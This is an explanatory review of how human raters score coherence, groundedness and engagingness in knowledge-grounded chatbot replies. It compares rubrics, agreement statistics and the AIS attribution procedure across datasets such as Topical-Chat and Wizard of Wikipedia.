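# Human ratings of coherence, groundedness and engagingness in knowledge-grounded dialogue

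## How replies based on supplied knowledge are rated

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a chatbot receives a piece of text along with the conversation so far and must write a reply that draws on that text. The text may be a single fact, a Wikipedia passage or a news article. Many different replies can be good, so comparing the chatbot's reply with the one a person wrote at that point is a poor guide to its quality. Researchers therefore ask people to score the replies. Common criteria are coherence (how well the reply continues the conversation), engagingness (how interesting the reply is, or how much the rater liked the conversation) and groundedness. Some papers use "groundedness" for whether the reply mentions the text, and others for whether the text supports what the reply states. Researchers use the scores to rank chatbots and to check automatic judges.

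Human ratings are still common, though less so than they were. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on computer-generated text from 2020 to 2025, about a quarter of them on dialogue. The share of papers with human ratings fell from 51% to 43% by 2025, when 46% of papers used a language model as a judge.

### The parts of the task

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she saw an octopus at the aquarium and that it looked bored. Her message is the context, meaning the turns before the reply. The chatbot is also given a fact, called the supplied knowledge, which here is that an octopus has three hearts. It replies, "Poor thing. Three hearts and nothing to get excited about!" A rater reads the context, the fact and the reply. The rater might then mark yes or no for whether the reply uses the fact, and score from 1 to 3 how well it follows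 from the woman's message.

Raters need to see the message to judge whether a reply is coherent. Without the sentence about hearts, a rater may still find the reply funny but cannot tell whether the chatbot got the number from its source or made it up.

### Three collections of conversations

Much of the evidence on these ratings comes from three datasets of conversations between paid online workers, who had some text on the screen while they chatted. A chatbot then takes over one person's side, and what that person wrote serves as the reference reply.

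Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. In each conversation, one worker, the "wizard", played a knowledgeable partner, and another, the "apprentice", played a curious learner. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system retrieved Wikipedia passages related to the topic and the last two messages. The wizard clicked the one sentence the reply would build on, or an option for no sentence. The apprentice saw neither the passages nor the wizard's choice. The clicks are useful to later researchers because they record which sentence the wizard meant to use.

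*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) describes about 11,000 conversations, first released in 2019, between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had no fixed roles. Each got a reading set, usually a Washington Post article plus Wikipedia introductions and Reddit "fun facts" about three people or things in it. The partners' sets could be identical or differ, for instance in the fun facts. Workers marked the source of every message and could choose "personal knowledge" as the source.

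To give a chatbot a single fact for each Topical-Chat reply, the researchers used a formula to pick the sentence in the reading set whose wording was closest to the reply. The fact is therefore a guess at what the person drew on, and a reply from personal knowledge may have no right fact. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had raters judge whether Topical-Chat replies used the fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistent with this problem, the original human replies averaged 0.72, against 0.96 for human replies newly written for the study.

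The last dataset, CMU-DoG, comes from *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) and contains 4,112 Mechanical Turk conversations about 30 films. The supplied text was the film's Wikipedia article, cut down to four short sections that appeared one after another as the chat went on. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker saw the text and had to persuade the other to watch or not watch the film. The instructions forbade that worker from using outside knowledge, which Topical-Chat allowed. In the other conversations, both workers saw the text. Zhou and colleagues classed 1,443 conversations as low quality because they shared so little wording with the document. Word overlap is a crude test, since a person can use a text without copying it, but human replies in these datasets are clearly not a uniform standard of good knowledge use.

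### Choices in setting up a rating

A rater can score one reply or a whole conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 contexts from Topical-Chat and paired each with six replies: four from a chatbot, the reference reply and a newly written human one. Three raters scored each of the 360 replies. The new human replies scored higher than the reference replies on every criterion, with 4.80 against 4.25 out of 5 for overall quality. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that whoever wrote the new replies had this kind of scoring in mind, while the workers who wrote the reference replies cared more about the conversation as a whole.

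Raters who score replies one at a time also miss faults that build up, such as a chatbot that keeps returning to the same fact. A single score for the whole conversation can catch these faults, but it depends on the rater's memory. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, collected both kinds of score from the same people and found that opinions of later turns tended to count for more in the final score than those of earlier turns.

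Raters either read a transcript or talk with the chatbot themselves. Transcripts are easy to reuse, and several people can rate the same one. People who talk with the chatbot experience it first-hand, but each has a different conversation, which nobody else can rate without reading the log. Groundedness is also harder to rate in live conversation, because a rater who sees only the conversation cannot check it against the source. In the live test by Dinan and colleagues, people chatted with a chatbot for three to five turns and then rated how much they had liked the conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers gauged knowledge by counting the words that the chatbot's messages shared with the topic's Wikipedia page.

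The answer format varies too. Five-point scales are common for rating generated text in general, according to *Natural Language Generation* (2025), but dialogue studies often mix formats. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used yes/no questions for most criteria and a scale from 0 to 3 for how effectively the reply used the fact. Mehri and Eskenazi started with a two-point scale for coherence and switched to a three-point scale after a trial round.

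In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two replies and picks one. Zhou and colleagues showed workers a single preceding message and two replies, one from a model that had the film text and one from a model that did not, and asked which was more engaging. Workers chose the model with the text 43.9% of the time and the other 36.4%, and most of the remaining answers were "No Preference". Such a choice shows which reply raters prefer but not how engaging either one is, so both could be dull. The number of pairings also grows quickly, and comparing six chatbots with one another takes 15. Scoring each chatbot separately avoids the need for pairings, but the scores can shift over time. Smith and colleagues found that their scores depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because the pool of workers changed, so they ran all four of their chatbots at the same time.

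Crowd workers are plentiful, and other researchers can hire similar ones to repeat a study. Trained annotators first practise on examples and get feedback, which makes novices more consistent, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Mehri and Eskenazi used six dialogue researchers because the instructions were long and the raters were to discuss a trial round and then each give many ratings, so that individual habits would show. Smith and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that experts agree more with one another and distinguish more clearly between systems, but are harder for other groups to recruit. Experts and crowd workers may both differ from the people who would use the chatbot.

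These choices can change the result, so a reported preference for one system means little without the rating format. Smith and colleagues had crowd workers rate the same chatbots in five formats, and no format was best in every comparison. One comparison was between a chatbot with extra training on conversations and one without. Workers who chose between the two at every turn favoured the trained one in 93% of conversations, but workers who compared two finished conversations favoured it only 70% of the time. In another comparison, the chatbots differed only in size. Workers favoured the larger one 49% of the time when they chose turn by turn, in effect a tie, and 60% of the time when they scored whole conversations separately. These were general chatbots, not systems working from a supplied text, so the percentages may not carry over.

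### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which ratings would be the same with other raters or on another occasion. Validity is the extent to which a rating measures the quality it is named after. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use, points out that a measure can be reliable without being valid.

A reply can get a perfect score for using supplied knowledge and still be false. Suppose a chatbot is given the fact that an octopus has three hearts, two for the gills and one for the body, but replies that two are for the body and one is for the gills. If ten raters are asked whether the reply uses the supplied fact, all ten will probably say yes, because it is plainly about the hearts. Their ratings would be highly reliable, and also a valid measure of knowledge use, meaning whether the reply mentions or refers to the supplied knowledge. But if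 a paper reports the score as "groundedness", readers may take it to measure attribution, which is whether the supplied knowledge supports everything the reply states. They would then wrongly conclude that the reply is accurate, and adding more raters would not correct the mistake.

In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) collected human judgments of attribution for about 12,000 chatbot turns because such systems often produce fluent replies that no relevant source supports.

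*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adopts several criteria for validity from Jacobs and Wallach, including whether a measure covers all the relevant aspects of a quality, whether it correlates with other measures of that quality, and whether it also picks up different qualities. High agreement between raters doesn't establish any of these. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. James warns that it may come from real ambiguity rather than careless work, and two people can differ over whether octopus hearts are interesting without either having misread the question. A strict definition of "interesting" would probably increase agreement, but the ratings might no longer measure what users mean by the word.

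### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement (p_o) is the share of replies to which two raters give the same score. If they answer yes or no on 100 replies and match on 90, p_o is 0.90. This measure doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. If each rater said yes to 90 of the 100 replies, chosen at random, they would still match on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 for yes, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for no).

Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

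κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. In the example, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each rater had said yes to only half the replies, p_e would be 0.50 and the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa can therefore be low even when the raters were careful, because nearly all the replies called for the same answer. Basic kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so on a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 lower it as much as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. Both versions handle only two raters, and Fleiss' kappa is usually used for more.

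Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same reply, and D_e is the average distance expected if the scores were unrelated to the replies. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores. The researcher chooses the distance measure, typically 0 or 1 for yes/no answers and the squared difference for numerical scores, and the result depends on that choice. Many social scientists look for an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

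For two raters who label everything with unordered categories, alpha is only roughly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although James calls them equivalent. Alpha estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled answers, whereas kappa uses each rater's answer frequencies separately, so the two values differ more when one rater says yes much more often than the other.

Correlation measures how closely one rater's scores rise and fall with another's. Pearson's r uses the scores and Spearman's ρ uses their ranks. Both ignore a constant difference in level. If one rater gives four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, but percent agreement is zero, kappa is −0.23, and alpha with squared differences is 0.71. When only the ranking of chatbots matters, this difference is harmless if both raters score every chatbot, but it can change which chatbot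 ranks first if different people score different chatbots.

Mehri and Eskenazi reported correlation instead of kappa because their scales were ordered and they also used correlation to test their automatic measure. Weighted kappa or an ordinal alpha would also have taken the order into account and, unlike correlation, would have been lower if one rater scored consistently more harshly than the others.

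All of these figures come from a single round of rating. A second round on another day might give different scores, since Smith and colleagues saw swings from day to day.

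## What the rating instructions ask

Readers need to know what question the raters answered to interpret an agreement figure. For Topical-Chat, they can easily check, because Mehri and Eskenazi printed their instructions word for word in an appendix. Later researchers have reused the scores under different names, and sometimes with different definitions.

### The Topical-Chat rubric

Each rater saw a conversation, a fact and several candidate replies, and used a rubric to give each reply six scores.

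| Criterion | Scale | What earns each score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0–1 | 0: the rater cannot tell what the writer is trying to say. 1: the rater can. |
| Natural | 1–3 | 1: unnatural. 2: strange, but not entirely unnatural. 3: natural. |
| Maintains context | 1–3 | 1: changes the topic drastically or ignores the conversation. 2: refers to the conversation in a limited way, for instance generically, and shifts the topic. 3: stays on topic and strongly acknowledges the conversation. |
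| Interesting | 1–3 | 1: generic and dull. 2: somewhat interesting, such as an opinion or a thought. 3: very interesting, or presents an interesting fact. |
| Uses knowledge | 0–1 | 0: does not mention or refer to the fact at all. 1: uses the fact well. |
| Overall quality | 1–5 | 1: completely invalid, so that the conversation would struggle to recover. 2: valid but otherwise poor. 3: no negative qualities and no positive ones. 4: good, but with a key flaw. 5: good, with no strong flaws. |

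The heading for overall quality in the appendix reads "1-3", evidently a misprint, since five scores follow it.

Mehri and Eskenazi wanted the ratings to depend little on personal taste. Because people disagree about whether a topic like football is interesting, they gave "interesting" a definition that they call somewhat rigid. They defined overall quality more loosely, and acknowledge that those scores partly reflect individual preferences. They also told raters to judge each criterion separately, so that bad grammar, for example, would not lower a reply's scores for context or interest. Raters were to consider their other answers only when giving the overall score.

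In the trial round, each rater scored 30 replies to five conversations, and Mehri and Eskenazi checked agreement on each question before they revised the instructions. The full round produced 1,080 sets of six scores, or 180 from each of the six raters if they shared the work equally. (Elsewhere in the paper the number of raters for Topical-Chat is five, which would make it 216.)

One small model generated all four chatbot replies to each context, using four different settings for how it picked the next word. The rubric suits chatbots like this one, whose output could be hard to follow. One sample reply that earns 0 for "understandable" describes the film Inception as "the first racing movie to be a woman". Current chatbots rarely write anything like this, so nearly all their replies would probably score 1 and the question would do little to distinguish between systems.

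### Two replies about Space Jam

The appendix contains sample replies with the scores they should get, and two of them come from the same conversation about basketball. One speaker has said that many NBA players go broke within five years of retiring. The other agrees and adds that a certain player would have lasted longer if he had shot his free throws "granny style".

The first sample reply begins "i agree" and then asks whether the partner knew that Space Jam is "the highest grossing basketball movie of all time". It gets 2 for context, and the definitions make the reason fairly clear. The phrase "i agree" could follow almost any opinion, and the reply then moves from free throws to films, though it stays with basketball. It gets 3, the maximum, for interest because it presents an interesting fact.

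The second sample reply gets 3 for both context and interest. It points out that players can earn money by starring in films, brings up Space Jam, and suggests that one of the broke retired players could be in the sequel. The mention of the film now follows from the earlier remark about money. But the reply also leaves out the word "basketball" and calls Space Jam the highest-grossing movie of all time, which is far from true. The definitions of context and interest give a rater no reason to take off a point for this mistake.

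A reply can also get the top score on one criterion and the bottom score on another. In a conversation about signs of the zodiac, one sample reply is that it's funny the Soviet Union sent a spacecraft to Venus. It gets 3 for "natural" because a person might well say it, and 1 for context because it doesn't fit the conversation.

### Gaps and overlaps in the definitions

The only two scores for knowledge use are 0, for a reply that doesn't mention the fact at all, and 1, for a reply that uses it well. A reply that mentions the fact but gets it wrong, like the one that mixes up the octopus's hearts, fits neither definition, though a rater who focuses on the word "well" could justify giving it 0. The earlier scale from 0 to 3 that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used for the same purpose had room for a half-successful attempt, but neither scale tests attribution.

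The criteria for interest and knowledge use overlap. Mehri and Eskenazi describe the supplied text to raters as "an interesting fact", and presenting an interesting fact is one of the two ways to score 3 for interest. A reply that only repeats the fact therefore qualifies for full marks on both, even if the rater finds it tedious. This wording alone probably explains some of the correlation between the two sets of scores.

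For the context question, raters judge whether the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation. A reply that politely changes the subject gets 2 at most, even though people often do this in conversation. When a chatbot's fact has little to do with the last message, a reply that uses it can lose a point for context but gain points for interest and knowledge use, as the first Space Jam reply does. The definition doesn't cover contradictions, so a chatbot that says it loves basketball in one message and hates it in the next still counts as staying on topic.

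For overall quality, a good reply with a "key flaw" gets 4 and a bland reply with no flaws gets 3, so this rating isn't a simple count of flaws either.

### Interest and knowledge use as formulas

The names began to change the following year. Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, tested automatic measures against the Topical-Chat scores, and referred to "interesting" as engagingness and to "uses knowledge" as groundedness. They also gave both terms a mathematical definition, which starts from the alignment of one text, a, with another, b:

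align(a → b) = ⟨α₁, α₂, …, α_N⟩

There is one α for each of the N words in text a (strictly, for each token, which may be part of a word). It lies between 0 and 1, and stands for the confidence that text b contains the information in that word. If y is the reply, x the conversation so far and c the supplied knowledge, then:

groundedness(y, c) = sum(align(y → c))

engagingness(y, x, c) = sum(align(y → [x, c]))

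The brackets mean that the conversation and the supplied knowledge form one long text.

The choice of a sum matters because unsupported words do not lower it. For document summaries, Deng and colleagues define a quality called consistency, also known as "faithfulness". Its formula also compares the output with the source, but takes the mean of the word scores. Suppose the supplied fact is that an octopus has three hearts, and that the alignment scores are perfect. The reply "Octopuses have three hearts" contains three words that count, since very common words such as "have" are excluded. All three match the fact, so the sum is 3 and the mean is 1. If the reply is "Octopuses have three hearts and purple bones", the words "purple" and "bones" have no support, so the sum is still 3 but the mean falls to 0.6.

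The invented bones therefore don't lower the chatbot's groundedness score, though the same reply would do badly on consistency. The sum measures how much of the supplied knowledge gets into the reply, which is a form of knowledge use, while the mean is much closer to attribution. Deng and colleagues chose the sum for dialogue because a chatbot, unlike a summariser, may add information of its own. That is a reasonable choice of what to reward in conversation, but a reply with a high groundedness score can still contain false statements.

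Their engagingness formula rewards much the same thing. It compares the reply with a text that includes the supplied knowledge, so with perfect alignment scores, any word that adds to groundedness also adds to engagingness. A good joke unrelated to the fact or the earlier messages adds nothing. This is a narrow idea of what makes a reply engaging, though it fits the Topical-Chat raters to some extent. With one version of the alignment model, the summed score correlated at 0.52 with their interest ratings, compared with 0.32 for the mean. Raters therefore seem to have favoured replies with more information, as one would expect when replies that present a fact get the top score. Length may be part of the explanation, since longer replies tend to have higher sums, and Deng and colleagues found that reply length alone predicted the ratings surprisingly well.

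### A footnote with new names

*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) completed the renaming in a footnote. The paper introduced UniEval, a model that scores a text by answering yes/no questions about it, and used the Topical-Chat ratings to test it. "Maintains context" became coherence, "interesting" became engagingness and "uses knowledge" became groundedness. "Natural" and "understandable" were only changed to nouns.

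The human scores stayed the same. In a paper of this kind, human "groundedness" ratings for Topical-Chat are answers to the 2020 question about using the fact.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the questions slightly. Mehri and Eskenazi had asked how well the reply uses the fact, although they allowed only two answers. Zhong and colleagues summarise this as whether the reply uses it. Their one-line definitions also omit the sample replies and the descriptions of each score, including the rule that a change of topic lowers the coherence score by a point. For engagingness, they ask UniEval whether the reply is "engaging and informative" given the conversation and the fact, but Mehri and Eskenazi had not asked the raters whether it was informative.

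UniEval's training data shows more exactly what Zhong and colleagues meant by groundedness. They made "yes" examples by rewording a sentence from the supplied knowledge, and "no" examples by taking a sentence from the knowledge supplied for a different conversation. UniEval thus learned to tell the right topic from the wrong one, but its training examples for groundedness included no replies that distort the right fact. Zhong and colleagues did create such examples for consistency in summaries, by changing numbers, swapping names and replacing words with their opposites. Like Deng and colleagues, they used a stricter test for summaries than for dialogue.

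### A stricter question in 2026

An LLM judge's rating instructions are its prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote several prompts for scoring the Topical-Chat replies. They credit the definitions in the basic prompt to Mehri and Eskenazi, but the names and nearly all the wording match the one-line versions by Zhong and colleagues.

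The basic prompt includes the instruction to "rate the summary", apparently left over from a prompt for news summaries. Its steps give a scale of 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but the required answer format gives 1 to 3, the range that the human raters used. A judge that follows the steps could therefore give a reply a 4, which no human rater could. The template also has spaces for the conversation and the reply, but none for the fact. The fact may have been included with the conversation. If it wasn't, the judge had to rate the reply without seeing the fact it was supposed to use.

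Choi and colleagues also wrote a more detailed prompt with a different question about knowledge. The judge must decide whether the reply "correctly uses and reflects" the supplied information, and should give a lower score if the reply makes unsupported claims, contradicts the context or ignores relevant facts. A human rater following the 2020 instructions would probably give the reply about the octopus with purple bones a 1, but under the 2026 wording it should get 0.

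A 0 has also become harder to interpret, because the scale still has only two points. The chatbot may have ignored the fact, which makes the reply uninformative, or used the fact and then made something up, which may mislead someone. A developer would want to fix these faults in different ways, and separate scores for knowledge use and attribution would distinguish them.

Other criteria also became more detailed. Contradictions now lower the coherence score, which they did not do in the 2020 rubric, and grammatical errors can lower the understandability score. Choi and colleagues report that more detailed instructions tended to make a judge's scores more reliable, in that the scores varied less when the prompt had trivial changes such as typing errors. But they consider a prompt with a different structure or framing to be in effect a new measuring instrument, which needs its own checks. Comparisons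 with people need the same caution, because a judge that used the detailed prompt and disagreed with the 2020 raters about a reply could be wrong, or could be correctly applying different criteria.

### One name, several questions

The same problem extends well beyond Topical-Chat. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020; a different Choi) reviewed 20 papers on open-ended chatbots from 2018 to 2020 and found 21 names for the qualities that people rated. Of those names, 11 appeared in only one paper each. "Engagingness" was one of these, and "groundedness" did not appear at all.

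Many of the names were near-synonyms. According to Finch and Choi, relevance, appropriateness, coherence, logic and sensibleness all referred to whether a reply suits the conversation. Readers can sort out this overlap by checking the definitions, but using the same name for different things is more misleading. One paper used "coherence" to mean that a reply was relevant to the message before it, while another used it to mean that the whole dialogue was free of irrelevant or illogical replies. "Informativeness" could refer to new information, unusual words or full use of the supplied knowledge, the last of which is the same as knowledge use.

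"Consistency" may be the term whose meaning varies most. One paper in Finch and Choi's survey used it to mean that writing is fluent and grammatical. Finch and Choi use it to mean that replies don't contradict what is already known about the chatbot, and Deng and colleagues use it to mean that a summary sticks to its source.

Even when papers used the same name for a quality, their scores were often not comparable. Nine papers had people rate fluency, on scales of 0–2, 0–3, 1–5 or 1–10. An average of 2 would be perfect on the 0–2 scale but close to the bottom of the 1–10 scale.

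Two of the 21 criteria applied only to chatbots that draw on a store of knowledge. "Correctness" was accuracy against real-world knowledge, and "knowledge relevance" was whether the knowledge in the reply suited the conversation. Neither measures attribution, because a reply can be true and on topic without support from the supplied text. Finch and Choi left both out of their eight proposed standard criteria because they don't apply to every dialogue system. That makes sense for a general list, but raters who use it to judge a knowledge-grounded chatbot won't be asked how the chatbot treats its source.

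In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, a survey they describe as preliminary, Liang and Li (2021) reviewed 105 papers from six conferences between 2016 and 2020. They counted more than 27 criteria and sorted them into seven groups, including writing quality, dialogue flow and user experience. By their count, half the uses of "coherence" meant relevance, consistency or maintaining context, and nearly half the uses of "fluency" meant grammar or naturalness. Some papers gave no definition.

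Those proportions depend on what one thinks the words should mean. Liang and Li took their definitions from dictionaries, research on education and linguistics, and chatbot papers, so what they count as misuse may just be a usage they would not have chosen. The two surveys also define some terms differently. "Correctness" means factual accuracy for Finch and Choi and good grammar for Liang and Li. One survey groups "appropriateness" with relevance, and the other groups it with overall quality.

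Liang and Li take both "engaging" and "interesting" to mean willingness to continue the dialogue, and argue that nobody can judge this from a single reply. They therefore recommend using the two criteria only to rate longer exchanges, which would rule out part of the Topical-Chat rubric. The objection is sound if engagingness means willingness to continue. It has less force against the 2020 question, because a rater can tell whether a single reply is generic or contains an interesting fact much more easily than she can tell whether she would like to keep talking. The live ratings that Dinan and colleagues collected came closer to measuring that willingness.

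## Studies that check each reply against its source

To judge attribution, raters have to compare everything a reply states with its source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for this, named Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Several later dialogue studies adapted it.

### The two steps of AIS

The rater first sees only the conversation and the reply, and answers yes or no: is all the information in the reply interpretable? The answer is no if it is unclear what a pronoun refers to or if the sentence is too garbled to follow. In one training example, a user asks how many NBA championships Michael Jordan won and the chatbot replies, "it is the best team in the NBA". The rater can't tell what "it" refers to, so the rating ends before the rater sees the source.

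If the answer is yes, the rater sees the source and answers a second yes/no question about whether it fully supports all the information in the reply. To decide, the rater puts "according to the document" in front of the reply and considers whether the result is accurate. Formally, a statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s".

Many replies have to be spelled out before raters can check them against the source. Suppose a user learns that George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* and asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old." The statement to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Linguists call this spelled-out version an explicature. Raters are told to paraphrase the reply using the earlier messages, and they must not use the source to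 work out what it means. They can do simple reasoning with the source when they check the statement, so a source that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the reply even if it doesn't mention his age.

The test is otherwise strict. In another training example, a chatbot replies that the New York subway first opened in "late 1904", but the source gives only the year. The correct answer is no, even though the subway did open in October. Misleading wording, missing context or a change to a small detail is enough to fail the whole reply.

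Raters don't see the source during the first step because people who can see it tend to fill in a reply's gaps. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding it was crucial for strict judgments. Judging in this order also keeps bad writing from lowering the attribution score. For example, on QReCC, a dataset of conversational questions and answers, they tested a small version of T5, an early Google language model, that could see the source but had no training on the task. Only 43% of its replies were interpretable, but 82.6% of those were attributable. Another small T5 had training but could not see the source. More of its replies were interpretable (57.8%), but only 25.2% of those were attributable. A single quality score would not have shown that the two models failed in different ways.

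The attribution percentage excludes replies that failed the first step, so it can make a chatbot that is often unintelligible look better than it is. About 36% of all the first model's replies passed both steps (0.43 × 0.826), compared with about 15% of the second's.

The raters were nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad with no background in linguistics. They trained on pilot rounds that required a written reason for every rating. Five of them judged each reply, and the majority judgment was final.

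### Relevance and truth

The instructions also tell raters to ignore whether the reply is relevant. People instinctively judge a reply as a whole, and Rashkin and colleagues needed several examples to explain the rule. In one conversation, a user asks in what era the British Invasion in music happened. The chatbot lists the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and other leading bands, almost word for word from the source, but gives no date. Raters marked the reply as attributable. Without the rule, some of them would probably have marked it down for not answering the question, and a low score could then have meant that a reply was either unsupported or irrelevant. But because AIS ignores relevance, a chatbot can score well by reciting its source to people who asked about something else, so AIS needs a separate rating of coherence.

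Raters must also ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. If a chatbot's source claims that an octopus has four hearts, the reply "An octopus has four hearts" is false but fully attributable. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) give annotators the same rule in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, where an answer that is clearly wrong by common knowledge still counts as supported if the article backs it up.

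A true reply can still be unsupported by its source. One human reference reply in QReCC correctly describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a show tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. Raters marked it as not attributable because the source, a passage about Liverpool football club, mentions the musical but not the year.

An attribution score is therefore a poor substitute for checking accuracy. Its advantage is that a rater needs only one document to assign it, while checking whether a statement is true may take a lot of research. Anyone who relies on the score still has to check the quality of the sources, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to a separate rating.

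### One missing word

The *Space Jam* replies from the Topical-Chat rubric show how much the two meanings of groundedness can differ. Suppose the supplied fact is that *Space Jam* is the highest-grossing basketball movie of all time, and the reply calls it the highest-grossing movie of all time.

The reply would probably get a 1 for using the fact. Under AIS, it passes the first step because anyone can understand it. The rater then tests the sentence "According to the fact, *Space Jam* is the highest-grossing movie of all time." That sentence is inaccurate because the fact compares *Space Jam* only with other basketball movies, so the reply fails.

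Here are some other possible replies to the same fact:

| Reply | Uses the fact? | Attributable? |
|---|---|---|
| "No basketball movie has made more money than *Space Jam*." | Yes | Yes |
| "*Space Jam* is the highest-grossing movie of all time." | Yes | No, because the fact covers only basketball movies |
| "My brother loves *Space Jam*, the top-grossing basketball movie ever." | Yes | No, because the fact doesn't mention a brother |
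| "Ha, good point!" | No | There is nothing to check |

The reply about the brother would be perfectly normal from a person, but a chatbot would have made the brother up.

### Wizard of Wikipedia under AIS

Rashkin and colleagues used AIS to rate replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, 200 from each of four systems and 200 human reference replies. To avoid small talk, they chose only replies to messages with a question mark. The source for each reply was the Wikipedia sentence paired with the original human reply. The systems date from 2018 to 2021, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

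| Who wrote the replies | Interpretable | Attributable (of the interpretable replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wizard of Wikipedia system | 84.4% | 19.8% |
| T5, trained on the dataset | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| Dodeca, a system trained on many dialogue tasks | 100% | 60.1% |
| T5 with controls for faithfulness | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| People (reference replies) | 100% | 15.6% |

The percentages exclude the 4% to 8.5% of replies in each group that raters flagged as impossible to judge, for instance because the text was corrupted.

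The controls raised T5's score from 39.8% to 92.4% by steering it towards replies that followed from the source, shared its wording and avoided the first person. All of these make a reply more likely to pass AIS, and so does copying the source word for word. When Rashkin and colleagues used AIS on news summaries, a system that only copied sentences from the article scored 99.4%. When a user asked the controlled T5 what a good age to have children was, it replied that "a good parent may be referred to as a 'good parent'". Raters rejected this as uninterpretable, but a clearer sentence from the source would have passed even if it had nothing to do with the question.

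The workers who wrote the human replies were supposed to be both informative and engaging. They could use the Wikipedia text as they saw fit, and often added their own thoughts and experiences, so the 15.6% for people does not mean that they got their facts wrong most of the time. In one conversation, a user who loves Kentucky asks whether the other person has ever been there. The worker mentions having parents from Kentucky and having visited the "east, south-central region state" a few times. The clumsy phrase comes from the source, but the source can't support the part about the parents or the visits, so the reply fails.

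The choice of replies may have lowered the figure further, because a question such as "have you ever been there?" invites a personal answer. Either way, the result undermines the use of these replies as a model of faithfulness, because a chatbot that imitates them well will also make false claims about itself, such as that it has parents.

Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that strict attribution can conflict with what people want from casual conversation. They also acknowledge that they don't know how best to evaluate a system meant to both inform and entertain, as knowledge-grounded chatbots often are.

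### Replies with nothing to check

Some replies, such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic," make no claim that a source could support. Raters limited to yes or no must either mark such a reply the same way as an invented fact or give the chatbot credit for avoiding the subject. Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) also doesn't cover questions and requests, which are common in conversation.

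Dziri and colleagues collected 12,288 replies for their benchmark, BEGIN, and annotators marked each one as fully attributable, not attributable or generic. A generic reply is vague enough to fit many conversations and provides no new information. The researchers reasoned that people often acknowledge each other's messages and admit ignorance, and that neither is as bad as a misleading statement. In one generic reply, from a conversation about the ending of a film about Facebook, the chatbot asks, "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?"

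The replies came from four models, each trained separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, with at least 1,000 replies from every combination of model and dataset. Three annotators saw the supplied text, the previous message and the reply, and each reply received the majority label. If all three chose different labels, Dziri and colleagues dropped the reply. They skipped the first step of AIS, which checks whether a reply is interpretable, because over 90% of the conversational replies in the AIS study had been. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.7, which is high enough for tentative conclusions by the usual standard.

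Overall, 70.1% of the replies were not attributable, 23.5% were attributable and 6.4% were generic. The replies came from models of the GPT-2 era. The model with controls for faithfulness did much better than the rest, with 30.8% of its replies not attributable. Models trained on Topical-Chat did worst, followed by those trained on CMU-DoG.

In a pilot round, Dziri and colleagues tried to sort the unattributable replies into those that were relevant but unsupported, those that contradicted the source and those that were off topic. They gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define and annotate. One of their sample replies suggests why, because no single label fits all of it. According to the source, Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and *Pokémon* has over 750 episodes. The chatbot replied that *Pokémon* appeared on TV in 1952, that Ringo Starr created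 it and George Carlin directed it, and that there were 100 episodes. The number of episodes contradicts the source, the date has no basis in it, and the part about Ringo Starr mixes up two of its facts.

Using one label for all of these avoids the problem, but it puts "I loved that film" in the same category as a false statement about the film. The generic label also doesn't record whether the source contained the answer, so a chatbot could avoid nearly all unsupported statements by always replying that it doesn't know. A low rate of unattributable replies is therefore a good result only if the rate of generic replies is also low.

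### What people add to the supplied text

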